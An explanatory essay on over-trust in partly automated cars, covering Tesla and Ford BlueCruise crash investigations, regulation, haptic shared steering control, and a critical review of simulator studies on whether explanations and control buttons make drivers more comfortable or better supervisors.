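Two crashes can't show how common over-trust is, and the national figures don't help much. Since 2021 American manufacturers have had to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within the previous 30 seconds. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, while nine other manufacturers had each reported fewer than ten. These counts are weak evidence of whose cars are safer, because manufacturers don't all learn of crashes in the same way. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas Ford found out about the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. The NTSB concludes that crashes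 with Level 2 systems are probably under-reported.

### Tesla's open cases

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating Tesla's systems since 2021, when it looked into crashes with parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. NHTSA's investigations since then have focused on Full Self-Driving.

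In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2.88 million Teslas, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as driving through red lights. According to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and in six of the crashes the car had entered a junction on red. In those six cases the car made the first mistake, but the supervisor failed to stop it in time.

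Another investigation concerns cameras obscured by glare, dust or similar conditions. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that NHTSA upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and followed nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is examining whether the car detects that its view has got worse and properly warns the driver not to rely on it.

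The latest crashes show how hard it is to tell from news reports whether a driver over-trusted the system. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators haven't confirmed that it was on, and the driver has an obvious motive to blame the car. Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach, crashed into oncoming traffic after bending down to pick up his phone. He had used the system for years and, according to Carscoops, wrongly assumed that it was on.

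Sometimes the problem is that the driver does step in. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reported a fatal crash in which the driver had overridden the automation, so the crash had some cause other than a failure to intervene.

### Monitoring, limits and names

People who expect supervisors to over-trust the car mostly want manufacturers to rely less on drivers' good intentions. Their best-known proposal is driver monitoring, in which a camera or a sensor in the steering wheel checks whether the driver is paying attention.

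How well this works depends on what the system counts as attention. Ford's camera triggered a warning after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a short glance at the road reset the clock. The San Antonio driver could therefore spend most of her time looking at the screen as long as she kept glancing up. The camera also couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB wants Ford to fix this and to add up short distractions over a longer period. It has also asked NHTSA to require effective monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems.

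Driver monitoring would probably have helped in San Antonio. It would have done much less for the Volvo drivers who looked straight at the bag and waited, because a camera can check where drivers are looking but not what they expect the car to do next.

That makes limits on the system itself more attractive, since they work even if the driver misunderstands the system. BlueCruise let drivers switch off emergency braking and set a cruising speed up to 20 mph over the limit, and it stayed available in work zones. The NTSB recommends that Ford require emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on and restrict speeding. It has also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that tie a system's top speed to what it can handle. None of this is binding yet. The NTSB complains that regulators still haven't acted on its 2017 recommendations about recording crash data, and in 2025 NHTSA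 dropped a plan to start work on such a rule.

Honest naming is the cheapest remedy. Tesla has renamed its system in connection with its attempt to enter the European market, from Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to Tesla Assisted Driving, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*. A name like "Full Self-Driving" can hardly help people understand that they are supposed to supervise. But the IIHS survey gives some reason to doubt that names matter most. More users of Super Cruise than of Autopilot were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, although "Super Cruise" promises little more than good cruise control. Super Cruise lets people take their hands off the wheel, and doing that safely for months may persuade them more than any name. (The three groups of owners may also have differed in other ways.)

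Europe has gone further than the United States in turning these ideas into rules. UN Regulation No. 171, which came into force in 2024, covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, give increasingly urgent warnings if she isn't, and bring itself to a controlled stop if she still doesn't respond. Manufacturers must also guard against foreseeable misuse and may not describe a system in a way that misleads customers about its abilities.

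Tesla's system remains disputed despite the regulation. Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium have provisionally approved it, and the EU could vote on it in December 2026. In July a Swedish authority recommended voting against the system unless Tesla removed the car's ability to break speed limits.

### Under-counted successes and untested explanations

Crash reports don't show that most drivers over-trust their cars, because they leave out the drivers who supervise well. A driver who brakes in time for a stopped car has no crash to report, so investigators see only the cases in which supervision failed and can't work out a failure rate from those. On Volvo's track, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object, but supervision that fails in more than a quarter of cases is still a weak safeguard.

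Drivers can also lose trust in the car as they use it. One of the Tesla drivers interviewed about switching off the automation was on a motorway in perfect weather when the car braked from 80 to about 40 mph for no reason. The driver then stopped using the system for about a month. The driver wasn't complacent, but whether this was calibrated trust or under-trust depends on how often the car brakes like this.

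*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a direct response to Bainbridge, objects that her field treats human variability as a flaw to be controlled, when it is an indispensable asset that makes many technical fixes work. Drivers do cope with many situations that no engineer planned for. That is a reason to keep a capable human in the car, as Bainbridge would have agreed, but it doesn't show that the human will still be alert after 17 uneventful hours.

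Supporters' other main reply, which is reasonable, is that these cases don't show that good explanations fail, because the drivers didn't get good ones. Ford's manual left out the rule about stationary vehicles. The Volvo drivers had a manual or a course beforehand and general reminders to pay attention, but the car gave them no message about the object when they needed one.

There is some evidence that knowing what to look for helps. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise situations in which the automation would predictably fail. The drivers changed how they watched the road before these failures, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did for unpredictable ones. The study was small, and predictable failures are inherently easier to deal with, but it suggests that drivers can use information if it points to a recognisable situation on the road ahead.

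The Volvo course also described a recognisable situation, and it didn't reliably work. A well-timed message might have worked, but once the lead car swerved, there were only about three seconds to tell the drivers that their car wasn't going to avoid the object. The car could have sent that message only if it had detected the object, and the course had warned the drivers that it didn't.

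## The case for sharing the steering continuously

Supporters of shared steering want the driver to keep steering the whole time while a motor pushes on the same wheel. She would feel in her hands where the automation was about to go, and she could correct it without having to take over first. Supporters would rather not depend on well-timed warnings, because they think drivers respond late when they have stopped steering and have to return to the task when a warning comes.

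Engineers call this haptic shared control ("haptic" means through touch). It combines explanation and control in one device, since the driver feels the automation's plan through the steering wheel and uses the same wheel to change it.

### The horse and the steering wheel

An influential early description comes from aviation. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003), a NASA report, criticised cockpits in which pilots gave commands to a computer and then supervised it. In some aircraft the control stick gave pilots no information about what the plane was doing, and the automation often surprised them.

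Flemisch and colleagues wanted people to be able to vary how much control they give a vehicle, as a rider can with a horse. Their report compares two ways of crossing a crowded park. A cyclist who is late for an appointment has to stop whenever he wants to read his map. A policeman on a horse can look around as he rides, because the horse avoids trees and people by itself and he can feel its movements through the seat and the reins. He can leave the path to the horse on a loose rein, or direct it himself on a tight rein. Flemisch and colleagues admitted that riding takes training and vigilance, and that it was premature to expect a machine as clever as a horse.

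*Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) sets out four requirements for sharing control through a steering wheel or pedal. The driver should always remain in control, receive continuous feedback about the automation, interact with it continuously, and benefit from sharing control by driving better or with less effort. In the paper's definition, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel, and the wheel's position still steers the car directly. If the automation added its own steering without moving the wheel, the driver could no longer feel where the car was going through her hands and would struggle to know when to disagree with the automation.

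### A spring on the wheel

The automation first uses its sensors to work out a path and the steering-wheel angle needed to follow it. One lane-keeping system that Abbink and Mulder helped to develop at Delft University of Technology looked 0.7 seconds ahead and calculated how far the car would be from its intended line. A motor then pushes the wheel towards the target angle. The further the wheel is from that angle, the harder the motor pushes, as if a spring connected the two. In its simplest form, the torque (turning force) is

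T = K × (A − W)

where T is the motor's torque in newton metres (N·m), K is the stiffness of the virtual spring, A is the automation's target angle and W is the wheel's actual angle. The driver feels this torque and can let the wheel turn, push the same way, or resist.

Her arms act roughly like a second spring, which pulls the wheel towards her own target angle, B. Its stiffness, D, rises when she tenses her muscles. Ignoring friction and the tyres' tendency to straighten the wheel, the wheel settles where the two pulls balance:

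W = (K × A + D × B) / (K + D)

This is an average of the two target angles that gives more weight to the stiffer spring. Suppose the automation has missed a cyclist and is heading straight on (A = 0°), while the driver wants to turn the wheel 20° to go round him. Her arms have a stiffness of 0.3 N·m per degree.

| Stiffness of the car's spring (N·m per degree) | Where the wheel settles | Torque she needs to hold it at 20° |
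|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15° | 2 N·m |
| 0.3 | 10° | 6 N·m |
| 0.9 | 5° | 18 N·m |

The driver gets most of the turn she wants with the softest spring, but only a quarter of it with the stiffest unless she pushes much harder. Designers can limit the motor's torque so that she can always overpower it. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) describes a wheel whose motor could produce 70 N·m but never applied more than 5 N·m of guidance. On a wheel 40 cm across, that is about the pull of a 2.5 kg bag hanging from the rim. With this limit, the driver in the example could hold the wheel at 20° with 5 N·m even against the stiffest spring.

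Abbink and colleagues call the forcefulness of the guidance its level of haptic authority. At zero the driver steers manually, and at a very high level the car effectively steers itself. No single level is best for every situation. A low level helps a driver who has seen a cyclist that the car has failed to detect, but a high level is better if only the car has detected the cyclist.

### How hard the wheel should push

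Abbink and colleagues describe experiments by Griffiths and Gillespie (2005) that showed both effects. Haptic guidance improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the demand on drivers' eyes by about 29%. But when the researchers put objects in the middle of the guided path, drivers worked harder and hit more of them than when steering manually. This happened even though the researchers had kept the guidance weak so that drivers could leave the path.

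Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019) point out in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority* that drivers tend to prefer weak guidance, so designers have to trade performance against acceptance. One solution is to vary the stiffness of the guidance. Abbink and Mulder had tried a spring that stiffened as the car moved away from the centre of the lane, but it conflicted more strongly with drivers who were happy to be slightly off centre. Zwaan and colleagues instead based the stiffness on how soon the car would cross the lane marking. In the simulations in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020), the automation gives way when the driver steers firmly enough. This works well when the driver is right, but the automation would also give way to a driver steering firmly into a cyclist.

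Another Delft design loosens the wheel when an obstacle appears ahead, so that it turns easily to either side. Once the driver has chosen a side, the motor guides her round. In a simulator, this reduced crashes compared with manual steering, and drivers responded at least a tenth of a second sooner. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites a similar result from Mulder and Abbink. With 1.4 seconds left before contact, drivers had a hit rate of 15.2% with shared control and 21.2% without it. Both results suggest that a push on the wheel can help drivers in an emergency, but the looser wheel works only if the car has detected the obstacle.

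These experiments compared shared control with ordinary driving, but the dispute about supervisors is over how sharing the steering compares with watching a car that steers itself. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debate this question, and one of them argues that haptic shared control may remedy six familiar pitfalls of automation, including loss of awareness, fading skills and misuse.

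### Sharing against taking turns

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. Meaningful human control is the principle that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people concerned, and that responsibility for what it does should be traceable to at least one human. The researchers examined whether drivers felt they had such control and whether their behaviour matched the feeling.

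The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the Delft university community. They used a motorized steering wheel and wore a virtual reality headset. The simulated car drove at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane country road, and they had no pedals. On each drive, which lasted under two minutes, they had to overtake nine slower vehicles while avoiding oncoming traffic. They completed one drive manually, four with shared control and four with traded control.

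Under traded control, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 N·m of steering torque, and gradually resumed after the torque had stayed below that level for a second. At some point on every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The researchers had told participants that the system might cause collisions and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

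The table shows how behaviour under shared control differed from that under traded control. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the results varied overall.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time when the car steered at the motorcyclist | Shorter by 1.33 |
| Driver's strongest push on the wheel | Weaker by 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer by 0.35 |
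| Number of takeovers | Higher by 1.37 |
| Opposing torques, steering reversals, smoothness, distance from the automation's path | No significant difference |

The difference in time to collision is the best evidence that shared control made driving safer, although it is fairly small. The number of takeovers is harder to interpret. Under shared control, George and colleagues counted a takeover whenever the driver began pushing against the motor, so many of these may have been small corrections. They also used different signs to detect a reaction in the two modes, which may explain part of the large gap in reaction time.

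Participants also rated each drive, and gave shared control higher scores for having enough control, understanding the car, working with it, safety and trust. They felt about equally responsible in both modes. The team had made no predictions about these ratings and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so it treats the differences as leads for further research.

Drivers' ratings often did not match their measured behaviour. The researchers predicted 15 links between the two, but confirmed only one and found a significant result in the opposite direction for another. Drivers who reacted later tended to feel more in control, the opposite of what the team expected. One possible reason is that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may make drivers feel more in control. Another is that drivers who felt more in control became complacent and reacted later. George and colleagues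 doubt this because drivers reacted faster and gave higher ratings with shared control. But their analysis had already adjusted for the control mode, so drivers who felt more in control within either mode could still have been more complacent.

The study confirmed that drivers felt the car understood them better when the steering wheel applied less opposing torque. But this impression was false, since the car followed a pre-recorded path and never adapted to anyone. A well-tuned wheel could therefore make drivers trust an automated car more without making the car any better at avoiding motorcyclists.

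Participants complained mainly that the wheel pushed against what they wanted to do. In both modes, some felt that the car was taking control away from them rather than sharing it. One said they felt less responsible when shared control forced them into moves. Another felt misunderstood when the car returned to its lane too early and nearly caused a crash. But gentle pushes helped some participants understand what the car was about to do.

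The experiment covered only about 14 minutes of driving per person, with simple versions of both modes and no take-over requests. The failures also favoured shared control, because each began with the wheel turning towards the motorcyclist, which a driver could feel. And because the car always made the mistake, the study couldn't show whether shared control would lead drivers to resist the car when it was right.

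Another experiment, on steering round obstacles, included mistakes by the human as well as the automation, so it is better evidence for haptic shared control than a study in which only the car fails. It compared haptic shared control with two arrangements that shifted authority between the human and the automation, and with the human or the automation driving alone. Sharing control reduced the number of obstacles hit when either made a mistake, but the two could also interfere with each other, which occasionally caused a hit when neither had made a mistake. Haptic shared control gave the best results overall.

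### When the car overrules the driver

Abbink and colleagues want the driver to always be able to overpower the automation. But a driver can steer into a car she hasn't seen. In *Designing a Guardian Angel*, Maurer, Erbach and colleagues consider a system that would override a manual driver if it detected an imminent accident and could avoid it.

The car could block the driver's input, for example by refusing to let her change lanes into another vehicle, or it could take control and steer or brake itself. Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Driver Responses to Authoritative Control Interventions in Highly Automated Driving*, tested both in a simulator with 18 people. Participants felt worse when the car blocked their input than when it took control. They responded more positively to interventions in safety-critical situations, and were willing to give the automation more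 control there. Whether drivers complain about forces against their intention, as they did in Delft, may therefore depend partly on whether they can see a good reason for those forces.

A follow-up study, *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving* (Dixon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the car could supply the reason for its interventions. In two simulated driving scenarios, 46 people received one of three variations of a text message after each intervention. Messages that included "why" information improved understanding, trust and appropriate reliance compared with messages that explained only how control was divided between the driver and the car.

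This is probably because a driver whose wheel has stopped responding already knows she has lost control, but may not know there is a vehicle in her blind spot.

Participants' judgements of the car's behaviour nevertheless depended much more on the scenario than on the text. They also looked at the display more often when the car took control away than when it blocked them. A good message can help drivers understand an intervention, but it may do little to make them approve of one that seems unnecessary.

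The study's abstract doesn't define "appropriate reliance". If it meant accepting interventions, and all the interventions were justified, the messages may simply have made people more accepting.

### What a push on the wheel can't do

Shared control gives up much of what people want from automation. The driver can't read, eat with both hands or sleep, and on a long motorway journey she may prefer a car that does all the steering. The argument for sharing weakens as the designer tries to relieve her of more of the work. If she relaxes her arms completely, D in the formula falls to zero and the wheel settles at the automation's target angle, even if that angle is wrong. If the guidance is strong enough to keep the car in its lane, she is then supervising with her hands on the wheel, as were most of the Volvo drivers who crashed under the hands-on rule.

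To keep the driver steering, the guidance has to be weak enough that the car would drift without her. In the experiments, drivers with this guidance steered more accurately and with less effort, but they still had to do the work of driving.

Drivers also can't feel some of the most dangerous failures through the wheel. When a car heads straight for a stationary vehicle that it hasn't detected, its target steering angle is zero, so a driver holding the wheel straight feels no torque. She would feel resistance only if she started to steer away, by which time she would already have noticed the danger. Shared control might still help by keeping her more alert, but that benefit is separate from the information in the torque.

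The drivers in both BlueCruise crashes also needed to brake, which they couldn't do with a steering wheel. Abbink and colleagues extended the idea to speed with an accelerator pedal that became stiffer as the car got closer to the one in front. The pedal kept the driver's foot involved in following, but it worked only if the system detected the car ahead.

Even when the driver feels a push, it conveys only a direction and a strength. A push to the left might mean that the car has detected a pothole, or that it has misidentified a shadow as one. George and colleagues recommend adding visual and audible cues, such as speech, to the forces, so shared control doesn't remove the need for explanations.

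It is also unclear how drivers would behave after months with such a car. Abbink and colleagues expected shared control to preserve skills and make mistakes easier to catch, but they acknowledged in 2011 that nobody had proved it and called for research on long-term trust and over-reliance. The Delft comparison included only 14 minutes of driving, which is too short to show long-term effects.

Haptic shared control has nothing to offer a passenger who isn't steering. She may be in the back seat or in a car without a wheel, and making her hold one would defeat the purpose of Level 4. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* describes a related concept, Conduct-by-Wire, which lets the driver delegate whole manoeuvres to the automation through a special interface. A passenger could use something like that without feeling the road through her hands, because she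 would choose what the car does and leave the steering to it.

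## Do the comfort rankings show that the pairing works?

Supporters of giving people both explanations and control expect the combination to make people more comfortable than either would alone. In two simulator experiments, people had both on the same drive, but they ranked the drives by comfort in only one of the experiments. Other such experiments may exist, but a single ranking by 36 people is too little evidence to claim that people often find the combination most comfortable.

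### Avgousti's three drives

The ranking comes from Avgousti's *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* (2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The 36 participants, most of them aged 26 or under, wore a virtual reality headset and rode in a simulated Level 5 car. They all took the same three drives in the same order.

| Drive | Explanations | Buttons | Length | Unusual events |
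|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 5 minutes | 2 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 5 minutes | 2 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 10 minutes | 5 |

In each event the car did something a passenger might not expect. When a van blocked the lane, for instance, the car stopped, waited for an oncoming vehicle to pass and then went round the van. On the third drive the car gave a short how and why explanation, such as "The car is stopping. Obstacle ahead". Half the participants read these messages and half heard them.

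The buttons were two keys on a keyboard. "Inform" made the car slow down, or creep forward if it had stopped. "Intervene" made a moving car stop and a stopping car drive on. After seven seconds the car went back to its normal behaviour.

At the end, participants ranked the three drives by comfort. Thirty-two of the 36 found the third drive the most comfortable, and the other four ranked it last. Avgousti asked people to begin with the drive they found least comfortable, so some of those four may have put their favourite first by mistake. Between the first two drives, 24 people preferred buttons alone and 12 preferred nothing. If people had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 15, so it is uncertain whether people really prefer buttons alone to nothing.

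The comments help explain why some people would rather have neither buttons nor explanations. One participant was more stressed with buttons but no explanations "because I feel like I HAVE to intervene". Another assumed on the first drive that the car was "properly tested before hitting the streets", but on the second felt obliged to watch the road and help the system. People given a button may conclude that the car needs their help, and without explanations they can't tell when. This fits the supporters' argument that control is worth less without explanations.

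### What else differed between the drives

The third drive was the only one with explanations, but it was also the last. By then people had spent ten minutes in the car and had got used to the headset. One participant gave this familiarity as a reason for feeling more comfortable on the third drive, and another had been too busy adapting during the first drive to focus on it. Familiarity alone can raise trust quickly, as it did in the study of adaptive cruise control.

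Avgousti tried to prevent such effects by making the drives equally difficult, but people get used to equally difficult drives too. Researchers usually deal with this by varying the order between participants, so that each version comes first, second and last equally often.

The second drive was partly a training session. Avgousti told participants to press the buttons as much as they could to learn what the buttons did, and too much pressing could cause a minor collision. On the third drive, they were to press only when they thought it necessary. Three participants mentioned crashing after pressing a button, and one of them warned that if the car is already stopping, pressing "Intervene" makes it drive on. A participant who ranked the second drive below the third may have disliked the crash rather than the lack of explanations.

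Avgousti also didn't offer explanations without buttons in any of the three drives. At least one participant might have liked that best, since they reported feeling most comfortable with explanations and "no control or responsibility for the outcome".

The ranking method may also have exaggerated the difference. People ranked the drives from a list that described them as having no buttons or explanations, buttons only, or buttons and explanations, so they could easily guess which version the researcher considered the most complete. Differences in comfort were much smaller in the online study in *Information vs situation*, where each person saw only one display, but that study used still pictures, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

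Avgousti takes it as a sign that explanations increase trust and satisfaction that 22 of the 26 people who spoke well of them ranked the third drive most comfortable. But 32 people gave it that ranking, so all ten who were less positive about the explanations must have done so too. Liking the explanations therefore doesn't account for the ranking, which might instead reflect people getting used to the car.

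### Liking the buttons and trusting the car

The thesis's main conclusion, that control buttons can raise trust, is based on a comparison between participants. Two coders read each person's comments and classed their view of the buttons as positive, negative, mixed or neutral. The 17 people with a positive view averaged 5.03 on a 7-point trust questionnaire, compared with 4.35 for the other 19. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur 4.7% of the time (p = 0.047).

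All 36 people had just used the buttons when they answered. Those who liked the buttons trusted the car more, but this could happen even if the buttons had no effect on trust. Someone who already likes automation will probably trust the car and also speak well of its buttons. This seems to matter in Avgousti's study, because people who said beforehand that they felt comfortable relying on automated systems tended to trust the car more afterwards (a correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

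The influence could also go the other way, if people who had come to trust the car rated everything about it more highly. Or a bad experience could lower both scores, since someone who has just crashed by pressing a button may well rate both the button and the car lower.

Avgousti's study cannot show whether buttons raise trust, because it did not measure trust both with and without them. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire only once, after the third drive. The "trust survey" they took before entering the simulated car consisted of a single statement to rate, about feeling comfortable with automated systems.

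The coding was also rough. One participant wrote that they had used the buttons once and "killed a biker", yet both coders classed that person's view of the buttons as positive. This was presumably because the same person felt more confident with buttons and explanations together. Both coders also gave a positive rating to the participant who was most comfortable without control.

Avgousti tested the hypotheses with six comparisons, and only this one had a p-value below 0.05. Six independent tests have about a one in four chance of producing at least one such result even if there are no real effects.

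Avgousti made a similar comparison for the explanations, but the figures conflict. The 26 people who liked the explanations averaged 4.88 on trust, and the other ten averaged 3.77. With the spreads given in the thesis, that difference is about 1.2 standard deviations and clearly significant (t is about 3), but the thesis reports 0.68 standard deviations and a t of 1.64, which isn't significant. The averages also imply a mean trust score of 4.57 for all 36 people, while the averages for the buttons imply 4.67 for the same people. At least one of the numbers must be wrong, so this comparison can't be used as evidence for or against explanations.

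The soundest comparison in the thesis is between spoken and written explanations, because Avgousti assigned people to those groups at random. Trust was 0.25 points higher in the group that heard the explanations, and that group pressed the buttons 1.06 more times on average, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

### A car that was always right

Avgousti lists what the car would do in each situation, depending on what the participant did.

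| Situation | "Inform" | "Intervene" | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road | The car slows down faster | The car ignores the obstacle and drives on | The car stops, then continues when it can |
| An obstacle partly blocks the road | The car continues even more slowly | The car stops for a few seconds | The car continues slowly |
| Normal driving | The car slows down for a while | The car stops, then resumes | The car drives on |

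Doing nothing was safe in every situation. The table has only one entry in which the car heads towards an obstacle, and that results from pressing a button. Avgousti chose this design deliberately, because she assumed that a Level 5 car would handle everything by itself and wanted to study unnecessary interventions. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations and control help people to correct a car that is wrong.

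On the third drive, people pressed the buttons about seven times on average, although there were only five events and none required a press. Those who liked the buttons pressed them less often than the others (6.18 times versus 8.52), but this difference could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the explanations reduced unnecessary pressing, because Avgousti recorded presses only on the third drive.

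Some of the presses may have been reasonable even though they prevented no collision. The car ignored red lights, had no indicators and sometimes passed close to parked cars. Avgousti's instructions mentioned the traffic lights, but one participant still hesitated over whether to stop the car at a red one. Avgousti acknowledges that calling an intervention wrong is partly a personal judgement, because people differ in how much distance they want from a stopped van.

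A few comments do describe what supporters of the pairing hope for. One participant knew from the explanations what the car was going to do, "so I knew if i had to intervene or not". Another thought the explanations could help them spot mistakes, though the car hadn't made any. But for some people the explanations came too late. One had already seen the obstacle and decided to slow down a second or two before the explanation appeared.

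### Explanations with a veto, and explanations alone

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) reports the other experiment that combined explanations and control. Thirty-two people used a driving simulator under four conditions: the car gave no explanation, explained its action beforehand, explained it afterwards, or explained it and then let the driver approve or disapprove.

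People trusted the car more and preferred it more strongly when explanations came before it acted. Anxiety, the closest of the four measures to comfort, did not differ, and neither did mental workload. The experiment therefore does not confirm a second time that people are most comfortable when they have both explanations and control.

*Balancing transparency and control* (Peintner, Manger and colleagues, 2025) varied only the explanations. In virtual reality, 44 people experienced a Level 4 car without explanations and with explanations at three levels of detail. The more detailed the explanations, the better people rated the experience and the more willing they were to accept the car. They also felt more in control and had less desire to take over. Peintner and colleagues call this an illusion of control, since the explanations gave people no more power over the car.

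This may also explain Avgousti's ranking. If explanations alone make people feel in control, the third drive might have been just as popular with the buttons disconnected.

However, explanations don't reduce everyone's desire for control. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), both vague and specific explanations made passengers less anxious. But one passenger who heard specific explanations wanted to take over because some of the car's decisions, and the reasons given for them, differed from their own.

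Comfort also depends on whether the explanations are correct. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested 232 people in a simulated driving study in which some explanations contained errors. The errors made people less comfortable relying on the car and led them to rate its driving ability lower, although the driving was identical. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, found that passengers became more anxious when specific explanations revealed errors in what the car had detected. Avgousti scripted the messages to match what the car did, so the third drive may have been more comfortable than a ride in a real car whose explanations are sometimes wrong.

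The three experiments that varied explanations, control or both on a simulated drive each left out at least one version.

| Experiment | Neither | Control only | Explanations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avgousti | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Du and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Peintner and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |

One experiment can't supply the evidence that another lacks, because the two tested different kinds of control and measured different things. In Avgousti's experiment, control meant a button that changed the car's behaviour for seven seconds, while in Du and colleagues' it meant approving or rejecting an action that the car had explained.

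### A two-by-two experiment with real failures

To separate the effects of explanations and control, researchers would have to test all four versions under the same conditions. This is called a two-by-two design, because each of the two features is either present or absent. From the average comfort score for each version, they could calculate

Interaction = (Both − Control only) − (Explanations only − Neither)

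The first bracket is how much comfort explanations add when people have control, and the second is how much they add when people don't. If the two are equal, the interaction is zero and the benefits simply add up. A positive interaction means that explanations and control each add more comfort when the other is present, as supporters claim. A negative one means that they partly replace or even hinder each other. Neither Avgousti nor Du and colleagues could have calculated the interaction, since each lacked one of the four scores.

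The table shows five possible results, with invented comfort scores on a 7-point scale.

| What the result would mean | Neither | Control only | Explanations only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits add up | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Only explanations matter | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Each needs the other | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Either is enough | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −2 |
| Control spoils the explanations | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | −2 |

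The combination scores 5 in every row, so we can't tell from a high score which row is correct. Most of Avgousti's participants preferred the combination to control alone, and control alone to nothing. People in the last row have the same preferences, but they would be most comfortable with explanations alone.

Researchers could have each participant try all four versions in random order, or randomly assign each person to one version. The first design needs fewer people, but someone who has experienced a failure on one drive would be warier on the next. Separate groups are therefore better if the car will make mistakes during the study.

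Studies would have to be large to detect an interaction. By a standard calculation, if explanations had an overall effect of half a standard deviation, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting it with 128 people in four groups of 32. They would need 512 people for the same chance of detecting an interaction of that size.

Anyone who got buttons would practise with them on a separate drive that wouldn't count. Everyone would then take a test drive of the same length and rate their comfort and trust straight afterwards, without being told about the other versions.

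The car would also have to mishandle some events. In Avgousti's scenario with the van, it might sometimes fail to detect the oncoming vehicle and pull out in front of it. The simulated car would then crash unless the person pressed in time. The explanations should depend only on what the simulated car had detected, so people would get the same message about the van whether or not the car had missed the other vehicle. If the researchers wrote a special warning for the failures, they would be testing a car that could detect its own mistakes.

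The failures would need to be rare, because people who expect one at every junction will watch more carefully than people in a car that nearly always drives well. The study would therefore need long drives or even more participants.

The researchers could give people without control a key to press whenever they would have stopped the car, and make clear that it only recorded their answer. The key presses would show whether explanations helped them notice failures. Only the two groups with working controls could show whether people acted in time on what they noticed.

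The comfort scores would then be more informative, because researchers could compare them with what people did. If people with both explanations and control were the most comfortable and were also better at judging when to step in than people with control alone, the combination would have worked. If they were the most comfortable but caught fewer failures, the explanations would have encouraged over-trust, and the designer of a Level 2 car should change them however much people liked them. If comfort rose but people caught the same number of failures, the explanations would be worth having for a more pleasant ride, but they wouldn't make supervision safer.

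People might also be less comfortable with the combination and yet catch more failures. If accurate explanations made it obvious how often the car misread the road, drivers would probably rank it below a car with control alone, even though they supervised it better.

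## Do explanations show people when not to rely on the car?

An explanation can make a driver more trusting in general, or it can help her tell when the car is right and when it's wrong. A questionnaire after a good ride would show higher trust either way.

Psychologists have a measure that separates the two, which they use for tasks such as spotting tumours on scans. Let H be the share of the car's mistakes in which the driver steps in, and F the share of its correct manoeuvres in which she steps in needlessly. Then

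d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1). A driver who steps in equally often in both cases scores zero, however often that is. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Steps in when the car is wrong | Steps in when the car is right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Reassuring explanation | 40% | 9% | 1.1 |
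| Informative explanation | 75% | 10% | 2.0 |

The reassuring explanation cuts the driver's needless interventions by more than half, but she also misses more of the car's mistakes. She is no better at telling those mistakes from correct driving. Few studies of explanations have recorded the data needed to calculate d′, which measures this ability.

### The most pleasant message and the safest one

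In a simulated automated driving study, Koo and colleagues (2015) compared messages that told people how the car was about to act, why, or both. Du and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that people felt most positive when told only why, drove most safely when told both, and drove least safely when told only how.

A manufacturer that chose its messages by asking drivers what they liked would therefore have picked the "why" explanation, and its customers would have driven less safely than they could have. The poor result for "how" explanations is also plausible, because a driver who hears only "the car is braking" has to look for the reason herself at a moment when she may need to act on it.

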